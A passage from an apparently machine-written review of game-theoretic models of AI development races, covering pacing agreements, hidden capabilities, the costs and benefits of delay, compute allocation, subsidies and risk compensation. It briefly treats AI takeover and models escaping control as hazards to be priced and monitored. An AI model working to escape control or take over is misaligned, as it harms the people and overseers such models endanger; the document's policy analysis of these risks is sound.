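Developers lose less by pacing when safety progress is faster. With a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 4% to 1% and the other from 10% to 2.5%, and both approach zero as *g* approaches 1. This might suggest that fast enough safety research would end the race by itself.

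The conclusion changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold. When *g* is close to 1, a racing developer moves away from the threshold very slowly, so the hazard stays small for years. Both the danger of racing and what a developer gives up by pacing then shrink, and racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances. In the example with *g* = 0.6 and a discount rate of 15%, racing is an equilibrium unless the hazard rises by more than about 5.3 percentage points per unit of distance. As *g* approaches 1, this cutoff falls to a lower limit of α(*r* − α + β), or 1.25 points. Pacing is also possible when the hazard rises by between 0.5 and 1.25 points per unit, so the outcome still depends on what the developers expect of each other.

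Patient developers also have more reason to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in a race. Lowering the discount rate from 15% to 12% reduces that limit from 1.25 points to 0.5. With a constant hazard, patience makes no difference because *r* cancels out of the comparison.

In all these cases, the threshold rises by itself. Real developers do much of the safety research, and the model doesn't explain why they would.

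### Hidden capabilities

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A developer that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for the whole lag. With *g* = 0.6 and a lag of one year, it gains a lead of 0.4 units before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead permanently if the rival then races at the same speed.

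The longer the lag, the more tempting this is. With the profit figures above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 15%, their formulas give these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | No lag at all |
| 4.5% | 11 months |
| 6% | 4.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Below 4%, pacing can't last even with a very short lag.

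Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, work inside the company. But they assume that a new capability brings neither profit nor danger until the developer deploys it. In practice, a developer can use an unreleased AI model to speed up its own research, and that model may already be dangerous. The lags in the table therefore illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be taken as estimates of how much secrecy is compatible with pacing.

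### If a stop is permanent

In a companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each developer decides only when to stop for good. In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard outweighs what a developer would gain by going on alone. A developer left alone at that point would stop too, so its rival can safely stop first.

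That point comes later than both developers would like. With the same profit figures and a hazard that starts at 2% a year and doubles annually, they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches α − β, or 10%, after 2.3 years. In equilibrium they continue until it reaches α, or 25%, after 3.6 years, which raises the total chance of disaster from 11% to 28%. If one stopped at 10%, the other would carry on alone, and the first couldn't restart in response. Developers that can restart can deter each other from continuing by threatening to do so, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows restraint at lower hazards.

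Stopping is harder when developers are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If the hazard is a constant 30% and the discount rate is 15%, the paper's formula implies that racing until disaster is an equilibrium when a developer takes more than 5.3 years on average to find out. When developers find out quickly enough, both stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, so they go somewhat too far. The overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

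Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. In their example, the hazard is so high that a race lasts only a year on average (taking their unit of time to be a year). If news takes two years on average to arrive, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each developer thinks the other has less than about a 9% chance of being rational. That much distrust leads to disaster even when both developers are rational and would prefer to stop.

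Faster news doesn't always help in this setting. Suppose the chance of facing a rational rival is 8%. With an average delay of three years in learning whether a rival has stopped, two rational developers can still stop at the same time. With a delay of one year, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. With a delay of six months, cooperation becomes possible again, because a developer that stops first can count on a rational rival to follow soon. The example assumes very low trust and an extreme hazard, so it shows that better monitoring can backfire, but not that it often would.

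### If waiting brings knowledge

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rivals who have another reason to wait, which is that they understand the technology better as time passes. Two states compete for a strategic advantage from the technology. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has some chance per period of moving up a level. At the highest level, it can deploy without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which represents the states' enmity and is less than 1.

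Suppose the states are level, one step short of full knowledge, and one expects the other to wait. If it also waits, it has an even chance of winning safely, and its expected loss is *e*/2. If it deploys now and the attempt settles the race, it either wins with no loss or causes a disaster, for a loss of 1. It should therefore wait if at least a fraction *e*/2 of such decisive attempts end in disaster. With enmity of 0.3, that threshold is 15%.

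Safety advances can therefore make a race more dangerous. In one example with enmity of 0.3, one state is ahead of the other. If the most powerful version a state has available carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster per deployment, both states deploy at full power throughout. If the chance is above about 20%, then in the safest equilibrium neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. An advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would end this restraint and increase the overall danger. Safety advances are more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high, because very hostile states would deploy anyway.

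Safety research can support or undermine pacing, depending on the kind of progress it makes. Raising *g* supports pacing because it increases how far developers can go without any danger, so they give up less by pacing. Reducing the hazard above the threshold can undermine pacing because it makes recklessness less deadly without rewarding developers for waiting. In the two-developer example, cutting that hazard from 5% to 3% would make permanent pacing impossible.

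### If holding back changes nothing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model to reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Two rivals can deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so ends the race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster in which each rival loses 400.

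- The rival that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −10.
- The other wins nothing but still faces the disaster, so it expects −0.2 × 400 = −80.

Being first is better by 70, even though the winner expects a loss. The expected cost of disaster is 80 whether a rival is first or second, so it cancels out. Each rival therefore prefers to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, however terrible the disaster would be. Deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 112.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 112.5 the "suicide region". Greater danger enlarges this region, since a disaster ten times as costly would raise the upper end to 1,012.5 and leave the lower end at 12.5.

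This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys, in which case both get 0 for now and more safety research could improve on the 80%. A developer confident that its rival would wait should also wait, because deploying has an expected payoff of −10. The suicide region therefore applies only to rivals that expect each other to deploy. Tan defends this expectation by modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. The firms that race at an expected loss in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are in a similar position, since dropping out doesn't protect them from a disaster that others cause.

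These models differ mainly in what happens when one developer holds back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the hazard, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival can respond by slowing too. In Tan's model, the rival deploys the same dangerous system, so holding back achieves nothing. Tan's assumption seems plausible for a final step that gives the winner lasting dominance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* better fits developers that release one model after another, keep earning money in second place and can resume at any time.

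The assumption also affects what monitoring can do. Tan expects reliable monitoring to ease the race as long as it shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end it could have the opposite effect, because a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 47% of the prize for the rivals to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

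### More than two developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) concludes that each developer has less reason to slow down when there are three or four developers instead of two. Gan calculates how much the hazard must fall per month of delay for a developer to accept the delay. In the paper's main example, the required fall is 5.0% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With more developers, each one's speed contributes less to the total hazard, so slowing down reduces the hazard less. Each developer also has more rivals from which to win customers by arriving early.

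The calculation assumes that adding a developer doesn't change the total hazard when all go at the same speed. If each new developer adds its own danger, the hurdle stops rising after the third developer, and developers may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

The number of developers also affects how the others respond when one slows down. Gan finds that when one of two developers slows slightly, the other slows too. With five developers, the others slow only if the prize for winning is more than 15 times what each developer is worth without it, and otherwise they speed up. But each developer in Gan's model chooses one constant level of research, so developers can't reward or punish each other over time.

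When developers can slow down and watch each other, a larger group may still be able to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for permanent stops extends to any number of developers. The last one still active would stop at the critical point, so the last two can stop, and so on back to the full group. But every developer must see every stop and trust that all the others reason in the same way. The danger remains if even one developer never stops, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

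Another problem arises when developers can adjust their speed and several are tied for the lead. The hazard in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends only on the most capable developer, so a leader that slows down alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

### Different beliefs about the danger

The models mostly assume that developers agree about the danger, but in practice each may think its own safeguards are the best. In Tan's example, suppose a developer gives itself an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival only 70%. Its expected loss from disaster if it comes second is then 0.3 × 400 = 120 instead of 80, so the advantage of being first rises from 70 to 110. Tan calls the extra 40 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the loss a disaster would cause, so the developer that fears disaster most can have the strongest reason to hurry. If each developer trusts its own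 safeguards more than its rival's, both speed up, and at least one of them is wrong about whose are better.

Disagreement about the hazard itself can also prevent pacing. Suppose the cutoffs are 4% and 10%, and one developer believes the hazard is 2% while the other believes it is 6%. The worried developer would pace if its rival did, but the optimist expects to gain more by racing whatever the other does. If new evidence raised only the worried developer's estimate, to 12%, that developer would slow down alone whenever it led at the threshold, and the optimist would race past it.

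## What a month of delay costs and what it buys

The models in the previous section are mostly built on the assumption that holding back makes AI safer. In practice, a developer that delays its next AI model by a month faces a less certain trade. Its researchers learn something in that month that makes later models less dangerous, but its existing models stay in use, and they may be dangerous too.

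### How much safety a year has to buy

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that safety progress takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe, they will build unsafe ones. AI systems that do safety research would get more done each month, but the number of months would still matter.

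Waiting also does harm, because safe, very advanced AI might cure diseases and prevent other disasters, and some people will die before it arrives. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and civilisation's risk of destruction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. Even if advanced AI would remove these risks entirely, another year of delay needs to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whether one counts the lives of people alive today or the survival of civilisation.

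How fast the risk falls therefore matters more than how large it is. If someone will eventually build the technology, a 50% risk that no research can reduce is no reason to wait, but a 5% risk that falls by two points a year is. So Carlsmith rejects the demand that development stop until someone has a formal proof of safety. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would usually benefit from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and would accept a somewhat longer delay.

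Carlsmith expects the first years of a delay to be the most valuable, because researchers can make the easiest safety discoveries then. A delay is also easiest to enforce in those years. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith's calculation shows how little a year of safety research has to lower the risk, but it doesn't measure how fast the research would lower it. Carlsmith finds it easy to believe that research would lower the risk by at least that much each year for a few years.

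### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up over time because each month gives the model new chances to escape control. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer adds, regardless of how long that takes.

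As an invented example, suppose a developer's current model carries a 1% risk of disaster per month and training its successor carries a 20% risk. If a month of safety research makes later models 8% less dangerous, waiting a month lowers the training risk from 20% to 18.4%. The wait adds 1 percentage point of risk from the current model but removes 1.6 points from training, so the total risk falls. If the training risk were only 10%, the research would remove just 0.8 points and waiting would raise the total risk. Waiting would also raise it if the researchers learned nothing that month.

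Gan's formula for the hazard at any moment is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard at the current level of capability, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means spending more months exposed to *h*. It also means that *S* is larger by the time the developer reaches each level. A year of safety research at the assumed rate multiplies all later hazard by 0.36.

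### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan applies this formula to a "takeoff", the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, developers use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

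These figures for the length and the risk come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation. It offers them "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan also presents the results as a scenario and repeats the main calculations with a 25% risk.

Large cuts to research compute cause relatively small delays. In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so halving the research share reduces speed to 71%. If the stock of compute stayed constant, the 18-month takeoff would take 25.5 months. But compute doubles every six months, so the slower developer has more of it in the later stages and finishes after 22.1 months. By Gan's formula, even cutting research from 50% of compute to 5% would extend the takeoff only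 to 33 months.

How far developers would go depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the whole takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a value of 1% means that a month of delay lowers the total by 0.01. At full speed, a month of delay lowers the total by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure, for a net value of about 8.3%.

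A developer deciding alone whether to arrive a month later weighs the gain in safety against two losses. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay makes everything it will earn worth 0.25% less. The delay also lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. Gan assumes that a year's head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 55%, which implies that a developer loses another 2.5% by waiting a month. In return, only its own models become safer. They account for a third of the industry's hazard, so the total hazard falls by a third of the value of a month. The developer accepts the delay only if that third is at least 2.75%, so a month must be worth at least 8.25%.

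For *N* developers, the condition is

value of a month ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers this is 0.75% + 7.5%.

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together. Nobody's odds of winning change, and a month of delay brings its full reduction in hazard, so the only loss left is the 0.25%. They should therefore keep slowing down until another month would remove less than 0.25% of hazard. That is a hurdle of about 3% over a year, compared with roughly 100% for a developer that decides alone. Carlsmith's hurdle of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year is lower than either because it is based on lives and excludes profits.

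The table gives Gan's results, including two hypothetical cases, each with one cause of racing removed. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula.

| Three developers | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts the harm its speed does to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Deciding alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
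| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 69 months shouldn't be taken literally. The developers would leave capability research with less than a thousandth of their compute while doubling their total compute every six months, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over the period. Gan acknowledges that this growth is assumed and that the developers' payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff. A delay of more than four years would also give secret projects plenty of time to catch up. The scenario in the last row is closer to something a government could attempt, and it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a third.

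### How much of the haste comes from the prize

A racing developer moves faster than the common rule would allow because it competes for the prize and because it ignores the hazard its speed imposes on its rivals. Gan tries to work out how much each adds to its speed.

If speed no longer affected who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if developers first began to count the harm to their rivals, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize after that would close only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because each cause magnifies the other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down needs three times as much benefit to make up for any disadvantage, including a worse chance at the prize.

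The contest accounts for 65% of the gap, averaged over the two orders. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44% (69% if it is taken first, 20% if second), and the uncounted harm to rivals becomes the larger cause.

The calculation also assumes part of its answer. Gan supposes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes this an equilibrium. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the uncounted harm don't explain. As Gan points out, the result shows only that those two causes can't explain such fast racing when a month of delay is worth 8.3%.

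Developers might instead race because they think the danger is small. In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers put more than half their compute into research even when there is no prize for speed. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, though these aren't specifically for a full-speed takeoff. How much the prize matters therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is, which is disputed and which the model can't settle.

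A faster takeoff would make developers less willing to slow down, even though they would have less time to prepare. If the takeoff lasts nine months at full speed and the risk is still 75%, delay adds 6.4% of hazard per month through exposure instead of 2.6%, while the benefit from knowledge hardly changes. With the same prize and the same *κ*, developers would put as much compute into research as the model allows (95%).

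The results depend most on how productive safety research is. If it produced no knowledge, every month of delay would add hazard, and neither racing developers nor a common rule would slow anything down. Gan bases the assumed rate of progress on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of safety cases, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, could lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, but the proposed system would also give companies reasons to use safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw any that misbehaved. Attributing the whole improvement to a year's delay therefore probably overstates how much each month of delay reduces the risk.

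### When only one developer slows down

Carlsmith describes two ways for a developer to hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", spending its advantage over the next developer on safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out of the race and perhaps publish safety research for others to use, while the remaining developers continue to create the danger.

By Gan's numbers, if one of the three developers cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at that level would achieve. A milder cut achieves a similar share. If one developer alone cuts to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

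A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last in this model, because each would gain by speeding up again and the others, with their constant speeds, couldn't respond.

Requiring more safety effort also reduces risk less when developers can still speed up their research. In Gan's model, if every developer must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With a common limit on research as well, it would fall to 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the safety audits six companies accepted in September 2026 will not slow the race. Racing developers in the model can leave no compute for customers only because the model ignores the revenue they would lose. Real developers would probably offset less of the extra safety effort.

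### Who should give up the compute

How much safety research delays a developer depends partly on where the compute for it comes from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same takeoff to compare taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. This time there is one developer, and a regulator sets its allocation. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe, but may not delay any capability by more than 12 months or reduce customers' service during the takeoff by more than 11.5%, which is about two months' worth.

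Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking it from customers causes no delay. In the main example, a percentage point of compute taken from research therefore reduces the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from customers.

But customers also lose from the slowdown, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends. If they could use all of that freed compute, taking a point from research would deprive them of 1.68 times as much service as taking the point from them directly. That is too much to give up for 25% more safety, so customers should provide the compute for safety. If they could use none of the freed compute, they would lose only 0.94 times as much, and research should contribute too. The two sources are equally good when customers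 would end up with 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff.

This threshold varies a good deal. If capability research initially takes more than 64% of compute, as Anthropic's accounts for 2026 suggest it may, slowing research causes the smaller loss however much compute customers could use later. This also holds if the regulator is willing to impose a loss of more than about 30% on customers, because each further cut hurts them more as their share shrinks. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan assumes and doesn't estimate.

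The case for slower progress depends on safety research being productive enough. If it were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down slightly would increase the danger at the main example's allocation. Extra safety compute would still help, but it would do more good if it were taken from the compute used to serve customers.

### Early or late

Timing matters more than the source, at least with the 11.5% limit. If customers give up the same share of compute throughout, safety research can get 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If safety research instead gets 26% for roughly the first 12 months and 5% for the last six, while customers give up the same amount in total, the chance falls to 52%. The best schedule Gan finds has twelve stages and lowers it to 51%. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the best schedule lowers it to 14%.

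None of this delays any capability. The 51% is close to the 47% that three developers could reach with a common rule and up to a year of delay, so spending money can achieve a good part of what delay achieves. Letting the regulator slow research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

Customers give up less when safety work is done early in the takeoff, because there is less compute and the models are weaker. Early work also comes before nearly all the danger, since Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. The case for early work relies on the assumption that learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not the amount, so that researchers learn as much from a quarter of a small stock as from a quarter of one several times larger. If the amount matters, early work loses some of its advantage.

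The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late, because extra time is worth more when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. A fixed limit on research compute adds most of its extra time earlier, while AI is still relatively weak. Gan's schedules instead assume that a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. Under that assumption, safety's share falls relative to customers' during the takeoff. For it to rise, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the period, which could happen if AI systems come to do most of that research.

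Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be also limits what a regulator can promise. The AI Futures Project suggests a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1% a month. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that developers need a minimum stock of safety knowledge to stay below such a cap. A regulator can therefore guarantee both the cap and a latest date for finishing development only if it knows a lower bound on how productive safety research will be.

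### Cheaper and dearer compute

Gan takes the supply of compute as given, but governments and cloud companies can change its price. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how such price changes affect safety. Developers in the model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but may also make its system harder to keep safe. The parameter θ measures how much harder, and a high θ means a large safety tax.

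Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 4 to 1) and doubles its compute for both performance and safety. Suppose also that performance, and safety at a given level of performance, each grow with the square root of compute. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 83%. If θ is 1.5, it falls to 77%, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

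Making compute more expensive for everyone therefore improves safety only when θ is high enough, in this case above 1. The general condition for identical developers is θ > α/β, where α measures how quickly safety grows with compute and β measures how quickly performance does. For a product such as a self-driving car, which customers won't buy unless it is safe, θ may be low or even negative, and cheaper compute would then improve safety. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does, so it isn't clear whether frontier AI meets the condition.

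A large enough subsidy for one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the other developers can't compete and the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If a developer earned more from every improvement, it would still want to use its cheap compute for performance. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because the developer that gets it buys more performance as well as more safety.

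Giving the subsidy to the more cautious developer often backfires. In one example, one of two developers expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other does, and halving the price of compute for the less cautious developer produces more safety than halving it for the more cautious one. The subsidy reduces the pressure on the less cautious developer to cut corners, and its rival won't give up much safety to keep up. If the more cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival cuts safety to stay in the race. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, but didn't prove that they hold in general. The more cautious developer was the better choice in some cases, such as when its rival thought safety was trivially easy and only the winner's system could cause a disaster.

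## How shared safety knowledge changes the incentives

Developers can learn about safety from each other as well as from their own research. Safety knowledge consists of methods, test results and incident reports that make AI safer to build or use. Capability knowledge, such as a more efficient training method, makes AI systems more powerful. A warning is evidence that a danger exists, whether or not anyone knows how to deal with it. These categories overlap. For example, a test showing that a model can break into well-defended computers is a warning, but rivals also learn from it that such a model is possible.

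### When careful developers lose less time

In the example of developers A and B, a developer that races alone wins with probability *w*, originally 0.8, because its careful rival spends time on safety work. If the two share methods that shorten this work without changing the risks of disaster, the lone racer has a smaller lead, so *w* falls.

If one developer races and the other is careful, the racer expects 75*w* and the careful developer expects 75(1 − *w*). Two careful developers still expect 47.5 each, and two racing developers expect 35 each.

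- Joint care becomes an equilibrium once 75*w* is no more than 47.5, which means *w* of about 0.63 or less.
- Joint racing stops being an equilibrium once 75(1 − *w*) is more than 35, which means *w* below about 0.53.

Between these two values, the game is a stag hunt. Below 0.53, each developer does best by being careful, whatever the other does. If care took no time, *w* would be 0.5. The shared methods therefore have to remove a little over half of the lone racer's advantage to make joint care possible, and almost nine tenths of it to rule out joint racing.

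Progress between those points also helps, because it reduces the trust that cooperation requires. A needs to expect a two-thirds chance that B will take care when *w* = 0.6, the value in the earlier stag hunt, but only a one-sixth chance when *w* = 0.55.

A developer can even gain by giving such a method away. Suppose only A has it, and it raises A's chance of winning to 0.6 when both developers are careful. B's own safety work is still slow, so if A is careful, B expects a payoff of 38 from being careful and 45 from racing. If B is careful, A expects 57 from being careful and 60 from racing. Each also does better by racing if the other races, so both race and expect 35. If A gives B the method, both can be careful and expect 47.5. A loses its advantage, but that advantage only helped when both were careful, and without sharing they would both have raced. A still has to trust B enough to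 be careful itself.

### When the same methods make racing safer

Many safety methods also help a developer that is racing. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and the shared knowledge lowers the chance of disaster to 2% if both developers are careful, 10% if one races, and 12% if both race.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 49 each | A 36, B 54 |
| **A races** | A 54, B 36 | 44 each |

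A again does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 54 instead of 49 if B is careful, and 44 instead of 36 if B races. Both race, but the shared knowledge has still left everyone better off, because each developer expects 44 instead of the 35 in the original race, and the chance of disaster is 12% instead of 30%.

The comparison is less favourable if the developers would otherwise have used the time-saving methods to cooperate. Each would then have had an expected payoff of 47.5, with a 5% chance of disaster. The extra knowledge makes every combination of choices safer, but the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 12% because the developers choose differently.

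In general, joint care is an equilibrium only if

*w* ≤ 0.5 × (chance of avoiding disaster if both are careful) / (chance of avoiding disaster if one races).

The new risks lower this limit from 0.63 to 0.54. A developer is deterred from racing alone by the danger its racing would add, and methods that protect everyone weaken this deterrent by reducing that danger. Methods that work only for developers who take the time to use them, such as a faster way to run a thorough test, preserve more of the deterrent.

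### Cheaper safety and greater risk-taking

Economists call this response risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), is a tool for exploring this effect in a race between AI developers. It is based on their working paper on the welfare effects of trade-offs between safety and performance. Each developer chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets developers accept more risk to outperform their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can wipe out the whole benefit, leaving systems as risky as before.

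How much of the benefit remains depends on how close developers already are to their performance boundary, the point where more performance would take too many resources. A developer that cares little about safety may already be there. It can't use a breakthrough to go faster, so any improvement in safety reduces risk. Developers that care somewhat about safety stay below the boundary and can still speed up. Small advances may therefore not make them safer, and total safety rises only once safety takes few enough resources for them to reach the boundary.

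Total risk can even increase, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The increase requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The rise from 5% to 12% in the example of A and B depends on an all-or-nothing choice and numbers picked to show the effect.

Competition isn't necessary for risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single developer that chooses a level of capability *C* after outsiders have done an amount *S* of safety work. It avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), in which case its payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is less than *k*. With *k* = 1, the formula gives these results:

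| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if capability can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |

With little safety work, the developer builds nothing dangerous. More safety work makes building worthwhile, and the developer then adds capability so quickly that the danger grows. Aviation followed a similar pattern. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because flying more recklessly offered passengers little extra benefit. In the last column, more safety work likewise starts to reduce the danger once capability reaches its limit.

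One reader of the essay replied that developers today don't hold back much for the sake of safety, so there is little restraint for safety work to undo. The reader added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead. The essay's author agreed that there is little restraint now but thought there was a good chance of that changing, for example through a successful pacing agreement. Safety advances could then tempt developers to speed up again, unless the agreement limited capability directly.

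Measurements in other fields suggest that risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain and takes time, so people are safer in the meantime. It is also partial in Gan's scenario, in which three developers race through an 18-month takeoff. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge each month and the developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, which would bring the chance back up to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

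Withholding safety knowledge wouldn't make these developers cautious, though. If safety research were a quarter less productive, waiting would improve safety so little that they would put 95% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 89%.

### Who pays for the research

Before developers can share a safety method, someone has to pay to find it. Suppose A and B are both racing, and a project costing 3 would lower the chance of disaster from 30% to 25%. The project would be worth 2.5 to each developer, or 5 in total, but neither would pay 3 for it alone. If they split the cost, each would pay 1.5 and have a net gain of 1.

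Trout expects this problem to be common in exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and large spillovers (benefits to people who didn't pay). A developer can justify publishing a method more easily than funding it, because a shared hazard gives the developer a reason to want its rivals to use the method too. If A had already completed the project and could achieve half of the reduction by using the method only on its own model, publishing would bring it another 1.25 at no extra cost, assuming the method wouldn't help B win.

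Some harms from AI fall outside the hazard that developers share. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that when someone uses AI to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer doesn't. Two developers could split the cost of research on this problem and still do too little of it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers coordinate their safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. If the project is voluntary, each developer can still stay out and wait for the results. Trout's proposed compulsory insurer would prevent this, because every developer would have to fund it and it could spend part of the money on research that benefits them all.

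### Safety methods that also raise capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models more reliable, and *Notes on risk compensation* suggests it may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. RLHF may also have helped developers build more capable models.

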